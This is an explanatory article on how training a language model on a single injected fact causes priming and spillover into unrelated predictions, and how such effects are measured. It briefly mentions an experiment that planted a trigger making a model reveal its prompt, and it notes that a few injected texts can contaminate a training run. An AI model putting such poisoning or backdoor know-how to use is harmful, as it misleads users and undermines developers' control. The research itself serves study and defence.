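# Priming and spillover when a language model learns a single new fact

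## How a model learns a fact, and what it means for the fact to spill over

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues trained a language model on a short invented text that ends by linking joy to the color vermilion. Afterwards the model also gave vermilion as a color of sand, polluted water and human skin, which are unrelated to joy.

An injected fact, such as this one about joy, is a statement that researchers add to the training data to measure its effects. The word that completes it, here "vermilion", is its keyword. *Spillover* is any change that learning the fact causes in the model's predictions on other text. *Priming* is the kind of spillover in which the keyword becomes more probable in other contexts. Developers continue training language models after the first large run, to update them or adapt them to a task, so these side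 effects also occur outside experiments.

### From a sentence to a change in the weights

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, usually a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, though people who work on injected facts tend to loosely call this next-word prediction. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

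The probabilities come out of a long calculation that depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that often run into the billions. The calculation ends with a raw score for each word in the vocabulary, the word's logit. A function known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(logit of the word) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

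Suppose only three words could follow "joy goes with the color": yellow with a logit of 4, red with 3 and vermilion with −2. Their probabilities are then about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. If training raises vermilion's logit to 3 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probabilities become about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Yellow and red become less likely even though their logits stay the same, because the probabilities must add up to one.

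The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. With natural logarithms, a word of probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3, and each tenfold drop in probability adds another 2.3, so a word of probability 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. Sun and colleagues found that a keyword's surprise before training predicts how strongly it will prime.

Training is meant to reduce surprise. The usual training loss, a single number for how badly the model predicts a text, is the average surprise of the text's tokens, each given the tokens before it. The keyword is only one of those tokens, so the loss for the vermilion text also covers the false claim about hurricanes that opens it.

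Calculus gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient. A gradient step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Sun and colleagues used 0.00005 with Adam, a common variant of the method that rescales the step separately for each parameter. One step on the vermilion text makes "vermilion" slightly more probable at the end of that text. Repeated steps can raise a word's probability from one in 100,000 to near certainty.

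A training step usually uses a batch of several texts. The training program runs the model on all of them, averages the errors and adjusts the weights once. Training on one item at a time can make the weights fluctuate, as Wollowski (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Large Language Models*. In the vermilion experiments, the injected text replaced one of the eight texts in a batch, and the other seven were ordinary training material.

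The ordinary material depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a huge and varied body of text. Continued pretraining uses more running text. Fine-tuning uses a smaller collection that developers choose to teach a task or a way of responding, such as questions paired with good answers. Sun and colleagues injected their facts both during continued pretraining on Wikipedia and during fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with responses. The gradient step works the same way in both.

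### Why the change reaches other sentences

A language model uses the same parameters for a sentence about joy and a sentence about sand, so a training step that improves one prediction also changes the parameters used for all the others. In a database, by contrast, each fact has its own record, and you can correct one record without changing the rest.

This is easiest to see in the last layer. By that point the model has converted the context into a list of numbers, its hidden representation *h*. The model also holds a list of numbers *w* for each word in the vocabulary, and the word's logit is the inner product of *h* and *w* (the sum of the products of their matching entries). A gradient step on the vermilion text moves vermilion's *w* slightly toward that text's *h*. The model uses the same *w* in every context, so the step also shifts vermilion's logit at the end of "The color of the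 sand typically is", where the model has some other representation *h′*. This shift is proportional to the inner product of *h* and *h′*, so it is larger when the two representations are more alike.

The step changes the earlier layers too. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, start from a formula that covers all the parameters at once. Let *a* be the word that the model is learning, in its context, and let *b* be any word in any other context. After one small step,

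change in log p(b) ≈ η × [gradient of log p(a)] · [gradient of log p(b)]

Each gradient points in the direction of the change to the weights that would raise its word's probability fastest. Learning *a* also makes *b* more probable if the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, and less probable if the angle is greater. To this approximation, *b*'s probability stays the same only when the gradients are exactly perpendicular, although many pairs may be close enough to perpendicular that the change is too small to notice. The formula holds for a single small step, because the gradients themselves change over many steps.

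In an earlier paper, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) used this kind of analysis to offer a hypothesis about why a fine-tuned model might answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. That is close to what happened with vermilion, though they studied fine-tuning on whole datasets.

Engineers could not simply remove this spillover, because if a training step on one text changed nothing elsewhere, a model could learn only the exact texts in its training data, and training would be pointless. The same sharing between texts produces both wanted and unwanted changes.

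### Four outcomes of learning a fact

Memorization is the intended result. The model now completes the passage about hurricanes and joy with "vermilion", which was improbable before training. This change is not spillover because it occurs within the learned text.

A model may also infer something true that the text leaves unstated. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models on statements about fictitious people. The training data gave both a city and a language for some people, and only a city for the rest. A model that learns that Raul lives in Paris should infer that he speaks French, and the models did this well. They also learned pairings with no causal basis. In the paper's illustration, the data pair places with programming languages, and the model concludes that Raul codes in Java. These experiments used many facts that share a pattern,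 whereas the vermilion text gives a single fact, with no pattern to learn.

After learning the vermilion text, a model described the color of polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", which is an example of priming. Nothing in the text supports this description. The model had become more likely to use the keyword wherever a sentence called for a color.

The remaining outcome is factual forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as forgotten when a model answers a question about it correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterward. In the paper's example, a model learns that Bergadena, an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, and then makes errors about real cities such as Milan. The evidence again comes from teaching models many facts. In the main experiment, the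 researchers fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts that the models already knew and 8,000 that they did not. Accuracy on a separate set of known facts, absent from the training data, peaked at 93 percent and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned the new facts. Accuracy held steady when the researchers left the new facts out, so the drop came from learning new facts and not from fine-tuning itself. The models forgot almost nothing when the new facts were about random identifiers (Loc_fcfb42 in place of Bergadena), even with a million such facts.

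Priming and factual forgetting can both lead a model to say false things after it learns something new, but priming is a rise in the new word's probability, while factual forgetting is the loss of an old answer. If a keyword's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the word has become a thousand times more probable, which is a lot of priming, but the combined probability of all other words has fallen by less than a thousandth. The old answer can easily survive that, as "muddy brown" did. Conversely, a model that learned about Bergadena and then placed Milan in Spain would have forgotten a fact without any priming of the word "Greece."

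The two can occur together. Sun and colleagues report prompts on which the keyword overtook an answer that had been highly probable. For example, the model's answer for the color of sand changed from gray to vermilion. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect across many facts in small models trained on invented biographies. In one set-up, the models stopped giving old answers because training had shifted probability toward the part of the vocabulary that contained the new answers. Many of the old answers later came back, even though the models had trained only on new facts since then. A wrong answer after training is therefore good evidence that the model no longer retrieves a fact, but weaker evidence that the fact is gone from the weights.

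### Where the word "priming" comes from

The term "priming" comes from experimental psychology, and Sun and colleagues cite two classic papers for it. In the older one, *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed twelve high school students two strings of letters, one above the other, and asked them to press a "yes" key if both were real words. The students took an average of 855 milliseconds for commonly associated pairs, such as bread and butter, and 940 milliseconds for unassociated pairs, such as bread and doctor. Meyer and Schvaneveldt called this 85-millisecond advantage "facilitation"; psychologists later called it semantic priming.

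By 1982 the word "priming" was in regular use. Tulving, Schacter and Stark (1982), in *Priming Effects in Word-Fragment Completion Are Independent of Recognition Memory*, defined it as the effect by which encountering a stimulus makes it easier to process the same stimulus later (direct priming) or a related one (indirect priming). Their 24 subjects studied 96 words and then tried to complete words with letters missing, for instance "pendulum" with four of its eight letters blank. They completed about 47 percent of the fragments of words they had studied, compared with roughly 31 percent for other words. A week later they still completed 46 percent of the fragments of studied words, although their ability to recognize which words had been on the list had dropped considerably.

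The term "priming" applies to language models only by loose analogy. Psychologists measure how quickly or how often a person succeeds at a task, and the effect they look for is usually an improvement. In a language model, priming is a rise in a word's probability, and the cases that attract attention are those in which the rise is a mistake. Also, butter comes to mind more readily after bread because the two are already associated, whereas sand and joy are linked only by appearing in sentences that call for a color. The fragment experiment is perhaps a closer parallel, because the word the subject encountered earlier comes back in a new setting, as vermilion does, and the effect lasts.

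The vermilion effect comes from the change in the model's weights. When the model completes the sentence about sand, the passage about joy is not in its input. Text in a prompt can also influence what a model writes next, and because it would be natural to call that priming too, the parallel could lead readers to confuse the two.

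## How the spillover of one fact is measured

The vermilion passage is one of 1,320 short texts in Outlandish, a dataset that Sun and colleagues built to measure priming. They trained a model on one text at a time. Before and after each training run, they recorded the probability the model assigned to the keyword, both in the text itself and as the next word after the test prompts, which are unfinished sentences about other things.

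### The Outlandish texts

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, wrote the texts. Each has one of twelve keywords in its last sentence. The keywords come from four themes: colors (mauve, vermilion, purple), places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti).

Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of eleven categories that run roughly from truth to nonsense. The first two categories are real facts, one in a longer style and one in a more succinct style. The next four are boring stories, rambling stories, encyclopedia articles about invented discoveries, and stories with many characters. The four after that are wild claims passed on by a friend, fantastical stories, stories set in a made-up land, and articles that contradict known facts. The last category is fantastical stories with their words shuffled.

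One of the succinct factual texts ends, "Most states require a bachelor degree to become a teacher." In one of the false texts, a compass measures the temperature of a geyser, with the needle "ultimately settling in the direction of the nearest haggis."

For most texts, Gemini had to use the keyword and two companion nouns, such as "geyser" and "compass" for haggis. It also had to avoid plurals and possessives, which led to some strange English. For example, a text of real facts about teachers' salaries ends by "brightly highlighting the economic realities of the teacher", and few readers would have guessed the last word. A text's category is therefore only a rough guide to how surprising its keyword is, and the researchers measured each keyword's probability in its text directly.

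The 1,320 texts use only twelve keywords, with 110 texts for each, so that the context can vary while the keyword and test prompts stay the same. Words differ in how common they are and how easily they fit a test prompt. If one text ended in "purple" and another in "mauve", a difference in priming could come from the word or from the text around it. With so few keywords, the dataset provides little evidence about how priming differs from word to word. Sun and colleagues list the size of the dataset among the study's limitations.

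### One experiment from start to finish

An experiment starts with a trained model and one Outlandish text. The researchers record the keyword probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the keyword at its place in the text. They also record the keyword's probability after each test prompt for its theme. The three color keywords, mauve, purple and vermilion, share the same test prompts, such as "The color of the sand typically is".

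Training then continues with the injected text as one of the eight examples in each batch. When the ordinary material is Alpaca, this lasts for 20 consecutive batches, so the model sees the injected text 20 times alongside 140 ordinary examples. With Wikipedia, the researchers used 40 batches, although 20 were enough to show the study's main result.

After the last batch, the researchers measure the same probabilities again. They then run the whole procedure separately for the next text, so the effects of different facts do not pile up in one model. (In one side experiment they injected two facts at once.)

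Covering the whole dataset takes 1,320 runs for each combination of model and training conditions, and the study did this for ten combinations. To save computation, several other experiments used only the first four keywords: vermilion, electrician, Tajikistan and haggis.

The models were PaLM-2 XS and S; FLAN, a version of PaLM-2 already fine-tuned on instructions; Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google; and Llama-7b from Meta. *How new data pollutes LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, an earlier workshop version of the study, identifies the Llama model as Llama-2-7b. These models are all small and old compared with those of late 2026, so applying the measurements to current systems is an extrapolation.

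### The two scores

The study turns these probabilities into two scores, and both are ratios of "after" to "before":

priming score = average over the test prompts of [p_after(keyword | test prompt) / p_before(keyword | test prompt)]

memorization score = p_after(keyword | injected text) / p_before(keyword | injected text)

The vertical bar means "given", and "injected text" here means the text up to the keyword. A score of 1 means the keyword's probability did not change, and a score of 10 means it became ten times as probable. The memorization score measures only the keyword, so a model could get a high score for the vermilion text without having learned the claim about hurricanes.

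An invented example with three test prompts shows how the priming score behaves.

| Test prompt about the color of | Keyword's probability before | Keyword's probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| sand | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 |
| polluted water | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| human skin | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The three ratios average 370, but the keyword's average probability after training is only 0.00073. At that probability, the keyword would appear about once in 1,400 samples of the next word.

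Most of the 370 comes from the prompt about skin. The keyword ends at the same probability for skin as for sand, but it started ten times lower for skin, so the skin ratio is ten times as large. Ratios with small denominators dominate the average, and the denominators are smallest where the keyword was initially least plausible. Averaging the probabilities before dividing gives 71 instead, and the geometric mean of the three ratios is 100. Sun and colleagues use the logarithm of the priming score in their correlations, which keeps a few extreme texts from dominating the results. But they take the logarithm after averaging over the prompts, so the skin prompt would still dominate its text's score.

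The starting probability also limits the score. Since no probability can exceed 1, the ratio for a prompt can't exceed 1 divided by the keyword's probability before training. The maximum score is 5 for a keyword that starts at 0.2 and a million for one that starts at one in a million. This makes it risky to compare scores between keywords. A rise from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a score of only 4 but would change most of the model's answers, whereas the rise that gives the 370 in the table would change almost none.

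Within a group of 110 texts that share a keyword, the problem mostly disappears. Every run with a given model starts from the same weights and uses the same test prompts, so the priming scores of all 110 texts have the same denominators. Any difference between the scores must come from the probabilities after training, which is perhaps the best argument for the dataset's design.

The memorization score's denominator is the keyword probability, which varies from text to text. If a model learns every text until the keyword is nearly certain, each memorization score will be close to 1 divided by the keyword probability, so surprising keywords will get high scores by arithmetic alone. The priming score's denominators come from other contexts, so this arithmetic does not produce the study's main finding, that keyword probability predicts priming.

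Both scores also include the effect of the ordinary training material. Twenty batches of Alpaca might by themselves make a model more or less likely to answer a prompt with a single color word. Researchers could correct for this by training on the same batches without the injected text, but the score's definition doesn't include such a baseline. The shift should be about the same for all texts that share a keyword, so it matters less for comparing those texts than for interpreting a single score as the effect of a single fact.

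### Does a higher score change what the model writes?

To check this, Sun and colleagues had PaLM-2 continue the test prompts for ten tokens at temperature 1, so each token was picked with the probability the model gave it. They then counted how often the keyword appeared. They report that it appeared more often when its probability had increased.

That is good evidence that priming is more than a tiny change in probabilities. But the check covered only the first four keywords and only PaLM-2. For the other eight keywords, and for Gemma and Llama, it is still an assumption that a given score corresponds to a visible change in the output.

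Sampling can also pick up cases that the priming score misses, because the score uses only the probability of the keyword immediately after the prompt. In the answer about polluted water, "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", the keyword is the tenth word. If the comma counts as a token, the keyword would fall outside a ten-token sample too. The formulas also refer to a single keyword token. If a vocabulary splits a rare word such as "vermilion" into several fragments, as some do, the score would depend on which fragment the researchers measured.

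For some test prompts, the study also gives the raw probabilities of the model's top answer before training and of the keyword before and after training. These are easier to interpret than a ratio because readers can see whether the keyword's probability only rose from one in a million to one in a thousand or came close to that of "gray" as the color of sand.

### Measures from knowledge editing

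Researchers in knowledge editing, who try to change one fact in a trained model without retraining it, had been measuring side effects for several years before the Outlandish study. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the CounterFact dataset for this purpose. It holds 21,919 records, each built on a false statement with a subject, a relation and an object. One record, reproduced in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), changes Selma Kurz's workplace from Vienna to London.

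Each CounterFact record comes with two rewordings of the statement and ten neighborhood prompts. A neighborhood prompt concerns another subject for whom the old answer is correct. In the Kurz record, one of them is about Leibniz, who worked in Vienna and should stay there after the edit. Meng and colleagues compute the following scores from these prompts:

- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one.
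- The paraphrase score is the same share for the reworded prompts.
- The neighborhood score is the share of neighborhood prompts for which the old answer, which is still correct there, remains more probable than the new one.

Spillover lowers the neighborhood score. In one example, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as Pierre Curie's field. With two of the editing methods they tried, the model then also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, an unrelated physicist. This looks a lot like priming. They also fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on one false statement at a time. The efficacy score was 100 percent, but the neighborhood score fell from 83 percent in the unedited model to about 10 percent.

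*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives general definitions of two measures that the Outlandish study later borrowed. *Locality* is the share of predictions on unrelated inputs that stay the same after an edit. *Portability* is the model's accuracy on questions whose answers should change because of the edit. These questions may refer to the subject by another name, ask about the relation in reverse or require one further step of reasoning. For example, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should place his student years in Ann Arbor instead of Dublin.

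High locality is good, while a high priming score is usually a sign of a problem. Locality falls whenever an unrelated prediction changes, whatever the new prediction is. The priming score rises only when the keyword becomes more probable, and it can rise a lot before any prediction changes. The priming score has no counterpart to portability, because it cannot distinguish changes that follow from the new fact from changes that do not.

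All of these measures depend heavily on the choice of test prompts. Yao and colleagues tested T-Patcher, an editing method that adds a neuron to the network for each correction, on GPT-J. Its locality was 96 percent when the unrelated inputs were general questions from another dataset, but 8 percent on CounterFact, where the unrelated inputs resembled the edited statement. A test with only the general questions would have suggested that the method had almost no side effects. Outlandish's test prompts share a theme with the injected text, so they also test for spillover where it is fairly likely.

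A test prompt can also include the edited statement. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) placed that statement before each CounterFact neighborhood prompt. The neighborhood score of GPT-J edited with ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, dropped from 79 to 33 percent. The unedited model's score also dropped, from 83 to 63 percent, so part of the decline came from the words in the prompt and the rest from the changed weights. The Outlandish test prompts do not contain the injected text, so they don't mix the two effects.

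### How the priming score relates to these measures

Sun and colleagues report that priming correlates with locality and portability, but they had to redefine both to suit free-flowing text. They define locality as the rise in the keyword's probability in an Outlandish text after the model has trained on a rewrite of that text. Portability is the same rise when the rewrite moves the keyword's sentence from the end to the beginning.

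Their version of locality is nearly the reverse of the usual one. Yao and colleagues measure whether unrelated predictions stay the same, whereas the adapted measure records how far learning carries over to another wording of the same content, which Yao and colleagues would class as generalization, a desired effect. The reported correlation therefore suggests that texts that prime strongly also carry over strongly to rewordings, but it does not establish that the priming score agrees with locality in the usual sense. Definitions of locality also vary within knowledge editing. *EAMET* (2025) defines it as the edited model's accuracy on neighboring prompts, which is not quite the share of predictions that stay the same.

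A practical reason for a new score was that the editing measures require a statement with a clear subject, relation and object, because their test prompts are made by swapping the subject or rewording the relation. It is hard to see what the neighbors would be for a story about a gray sculpture that ends by mentioning that the artist was from Tajikistan, and harder still for a text of shuffled words. The priming score requires only a keyword and a set of prompts that the keyword could answer.

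Sun and colleagues also ran the same training and testing procedure on CounterFact, using the first 100 statements whose subject matter fitted Outlandish, mostly about places and jobs. These statements produced a narrower range of priming than the Outlandish texts did. That would be expected of short statements that are all false by design, but the comparison is uneven because a sample of 100 tends to cover a narrower range than a sample of 1,320.

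### Changes that the keyword's probability does not reveal

The priming score measures only one word. If a model learns the vermilion text and then starts to describe sand as scarlet or red, the score does not change, even though the new fact has affected the answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and leave synonyms, broader terms and related words to future work. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give an example from knowledge editing. After they edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre in a prompt also raised the logits of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". CounterFact's scores compare only the old answer with the new one, here Paris with Rome, so they would not detect this effect.

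As a remedy, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues compare the whole distribution over the next word before and after the edit, using a standard quantity from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all words of p_before(word) × log[p_before(word) / p_after(word)]

The divergence is zero if no probability has changed. It would respond to changes in "scarlet" and "Vatican" as well as the keyword, and to the decline of an old answer. But each word's term is weighted by its probability before training, so the divergence is rather insensitive to rare words. Suppose a keyword rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 and all other words lose probability in proportion. The ratio is 100, but the divergence (with natural logarithms) is only about 0.0009. If an old answer falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the other words gain in proportion, the divergence is about 0.33. A study would ideally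 report both measures, because the priming score is good at detecting a rise in a rare word and the divergence is good at detecting damage to common answers.

The priming score also doesn't show whether the model has lost its old answer, which is the more serious omission in practice. A keyword whose probability rises from a given starting point to 0.3 gets the same score whether it has overtaken the old answer or the old answer is still ahead at 0.6. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to track the old answer too, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

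## What one injected fact changes elsewhere

Sun and colleagues report that in the vermilion experiment, the keyword replaced even answers that the model had given a high probability, such as gray for sand.

A high probability protects an answer less than one might expect. Suppose a model gives gray a probability of 0.8 as the color of sand, and vermilion 0.00001. To make vermilion as likely as gray, training has to close a gap of about 11.3 between their logits. If gray had a probability of only 0.1, the gap would still be about 9.2. Most of the gap comes from vermilion's low probability, so training that makes vermilion a serious candidate where the model was undecided is almost strong enough to displace a firm answer too.

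### Prompts about other themes

The test prompts about sand, skin and water are all completed with a color, as is the injected text. Sun and colleagues also tried prompts from other themes, such as countries or jobs after the model had learned a text about a color. Priming was much weaker on these prompts but still present. They made this comparison on PaLM-2 with four keywords, one from each theme.

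This comparison apparently used counts of how often the keyword appeared in sampled text, not the priming score. Counts reflect what a user would see, and by that measure a single fact spreads mostly within its theme. But they cannot show whether training affected the other themes less. "Vermilion" is far less likely after a prompt about jobs than after one about sand. Suppose its probability starts at one in a billion for jobs and one in 100,000 for sand, and training makes it a hundred times more likely in both places. It then ends at one in ten million for jobs and one in a thousand for sand. The samples would show priming only for sand, even though both probabilities rose by the same factor.

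The experiment also has only two distances, the same theme or a different one. Sentences about paint, clothing or sunsets, where a color word is possible but not required, would fall between the two. They are probably more common in ordinary text than sentences that require one.

### How few exposures are enough

The standard experiment includes the injected text in every batch, but ordinary training data rarely repeat a text that often. Sun and colleagues therefore fine-tuned PaLM-2 XS on Alpaca with the text included once every K batches, and varied K from 1 to 50. At K = 50, the injected text is one example in 400.

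At every spacing, texts with less probable keywords still primed more. At K = 20, this pattern was already clear after three exposures among 325 ordinary examples, with the third exposure coming 40 batches after the first. Sun and colleagues conclude that a training run is easy to contaminate.

Three exposures are enough to produce a measurable effect. The result does not establish that they are enough to produce visible errors, because it concerns the pattern across texts and not the size of the effect.

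The number three also depends on the batch size, which Sun and colleagues kept at eight to save computation. An injected text contributes 1/8 of the average gradient in a batch of eight and 1/512 in a batch of 512. Adam rescales the steps, so the exact effect is hard to predict, but a developer who uses large batches should not expect the same dose to have the same result.

### Two facts at once

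Real training data contain more than one new fact, so Sun and colleagues also taught the model two facts at once. They paired each text with one from a different theme and put both in every batch, along with six ordinary examples. Each fact primed about as much as it had alone, with no statistically significant difference, and the link between keyword probability and priming held for both.

This was the easiest case for independence. The two facts had different themes, and priming across themes is weak, so neither fact was likely to have much effect on the other's test prompts. Two colors would be a harder test, because both could be primed as answers to the same prompts. Suppose vermilion would reach a probability of 0.6 as the color of sand if its text were learned alone, and so would mauve. If learning both texts combined the two rises in logits, each word would end at about 0.375. Both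 priming scores would be lower than if each text had been learned alone, but the probability of a wrong color would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

Experiments with larger injections also suggest that similarity matters. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments inside one training run of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. One taught the model about invented entities, and another planted a trigger that makes it reveal its prompt. To check for interference, they took a partly trained copy of the model, replaced about 1 percent of its training data with the material from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of the others. They found no significant effects. But when they did the same with the answers to standard benchmarks, the benchmarks affected each other. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy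 on the harder set ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points.

We can therefore infer little from the two-fact test about a document with fifty new facts on one subject, and even less about thousands of facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy dropped after they taught a model thousands of facts, and that the drop leveled off once the model had learned them. But that drop was factual forgetting, not priming, so it doesn't show how the two-fact result scales.

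### The same text in the prompt

A developer can also put the new text in the prompt without changing the weights. Sun and colleagues tried this with all 1,320 Outlandish texts on PaLM-2 XS. Each prompt opened with "Here is a very strange new story that I learned is true", followed by the text. The prompt continued with "Accepting that this story is true, numerous strange consequences can be drawn", then "For instance:" and a test prompt.

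Some researchers have argued that a language model can carry out something like gradient steps internally on the material in its prompt. If so, reading a text might have side effects similar to those of training on it, including priming. In the experiment, the link between keyword probability and priming was much weaker when the text was in the prompt than after training, though it was somewhat visible for a few keywords, such as "electrician". Sun and colleagues tentatively suggest that learning from a prompt differs from learning through training.

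A weak link does not show that there was little priming. The link would be weak if the prompt left the keyword's probability unchanged, but also if it raised that probability by about the same amount for every text, surprising or not. The second case is quite possible because the prompt is a request for strange consequences, and vermilion sand is a reasonable answer. But calling the text a strange story could also lead the model to treat it as an exception that has no bearing on sand. A neutral wording, or the same wording around a text without the keyword, would help to separate these effects, but the study reports only one version of the prompt.

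Other work shows that irrelevant material in a prompt affects what models write. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, named this effect semantic leakage and found it in 13 leading models. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) gives an example close to the vermilion case, in which a prompt introduces a student named Ivory and asks for her favorite color.

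*Guilt by Association* (2026) measures leakage by generating text with and without an irrelevant concept in the prompt, such as a liking for koalas, and checking which output is closer in meaning to the concept. Without leakage, the output generated with the concept would be closer about half the time. It was closer more often than that for every model tested, even when one person in the prompt liked koalas and the model was asked about another person's favorite food.

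*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025), which tests emotional but irrelevant phrases, reports that a prompt's framing also significantly affects how much leaks into the answer. None of these papers measures the probability of a keyword, so they do not contradict the Outlandish result. But given their findings, one unusual prompt is too little evidence to conclude that putting a fact in the prompt avoids spillover.

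### Spillover from thousands of documents

Priming concerns one word. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues measured spillover across whole documents, with much better controls. They wanted to know whether anyone could tell from a finished model that a particular document had been in its training data, so they had to separate the effect of training on that document from the effect of training on similar ones.

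Banaei and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, as Bordt and Pawelczyk had. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data, their order, and copies of the model from various points in training. Banaei's team started from the copy made just before the last 50 billion tokens of training. They repeated this last stage with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2 percent of the chunks of text with their own documents. The institute's original run served as the control.

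The new documents were mostly scientific papers from the arXiv repository, Wikipedia pages and posts from the Stack Exchange question sites. Banaei and colleagues arranged the candidates in 7,814 pairs, so that both documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict. A coin flip decided which of the two went into the training data. They then calculated:

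gain of a document = its average log-probability per token in the new model − the same average in the control

effect of membership = average over pairs of [gain of the injected document − gain of its partner]

In each of 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, one document was injected once. The effect of being injected was +0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token. The injected document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of the pairs.

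The partners also gained, although neither model had trained on them. ArXiv papers outside the training data gained an average of 0.0421 nats per token, which makes each token about 4 percent more probable. Membership in the training data added only 0.0232 for arXiv papers. An injected paper therefore gained about 0.065 in total, and nearly two thirds of that would have come from the other changes Banaei and colleagues made, even if the paper had been left out. Wikipedia pages outside the training data gained 0.0107 and Stack Exchange posts 0.0066.

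Chance differences between training runs are too small to explain these gains. The institute also trained a version on the same data in a different order. On documents that neither run had seen, this version differed from the control by an average of only 0.0001.

The pattern partly resembles priming within a theme. ArXiv papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million injected tokens, and other arXiv papers gained most. But the amount of text does not fully explain the gains, because edited versions of Wikipedia pages made up more of the injected tokens than plain Wikipedia pages and gained less. Banaei and colleagues therefore claim that the spillover is large, but not that it grows in step with the amount of injected text.

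In this experiment, the model was trained on thousands of injected documents together, so the result is not evidence about a single fact. The injection was more than ten thousand times larger than twenty exposures to an Outlandish text, which come to a few thousand tokens at most. Banaei and colleagues note that an experiment with one added document would not show the same spread. However, the injected tokens were only 0.135 percent of the training data in this stage, while the vermilion text made up an eighth of each batch that contained it.

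A model that reads many scientific papers should get better at predicting them, so most of this spillover is probably welcome, whereas calling sand vermilion is a mistake. An average over all the tokens of a document would also barely reflect priming, because one rare word could become a thousand times more probable in the wrong places and hardly change the average.

Studies of single facts also need a control. If Banaei and colleagues had compared the injected papers only with the earlier run, they would have attributed to each paper almost three times its own effect. The Outlandish scores have no comparable baseline.

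### Newer models and later training

The evidence on single-fact priming comes from one research team and from models released in 2023 and early 2024. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Larger models may be at least as susceptible to priming. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained models of four sizes, from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and found that the effects of their injected data generally grew with size, but they did not measure priming.

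In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) ran the closest experiment with a single text. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small, old model design, with 124 million parameters, from scratch. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a batch. The new row contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented one, or random characters. A fourth group of models trained without any replacement.

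Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage about a person predicted that passage about 0.04 nats per token better than the models that had seen the other passage. This held for all eight random starting points. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference.

Fifty steps after the replacement, the weights of the altered models were still very close to those of their unaltered counterparts. By the end of training, the distance between them was 44 percent of the distance between two models with different random starting points, even though their predictions differed little. Random characters moved the weights as far as a real passage did. Small differences evidently compound during training, whatever caused them, so a large change in the weights is not a sign that a text has had wide effects on the model's predictions.

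Banaei and colleagues saw the same fading in a larger model. The effect of membership fell to 68 percent of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further training steps, and to 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.0232 nats per token for one exposure to 0.7258 for 32.

These figures describe memory for the injected text, and priming could fade faster or more slowly. Sun and colleagues tested their models after the injections ended, without further ordinary training. Their spaced runs come closest to testing persistence. The longest gap between exposures in those runs was 50 batches of eight examples, or about 400 examples, which is less text than a single training step covered in the OLMo 2 experiment.

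## Surprise before training as a predictor of priming

Some Outlandish texts caused strong priming and others caused almost none. Sun and colleagues looked for a measurement made before training that would predict the difference. They took eight measurements of each of the 1,320 texts and correlated each measurement with the logarithm of the priming score the text later produced.

### What predicted priming

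Some of the measurements, such as length and readability, depend only on the text. Others also depend on the model, such as the text's overall loss, the keyword's probability, and the keyword's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible words at the keyword's position.

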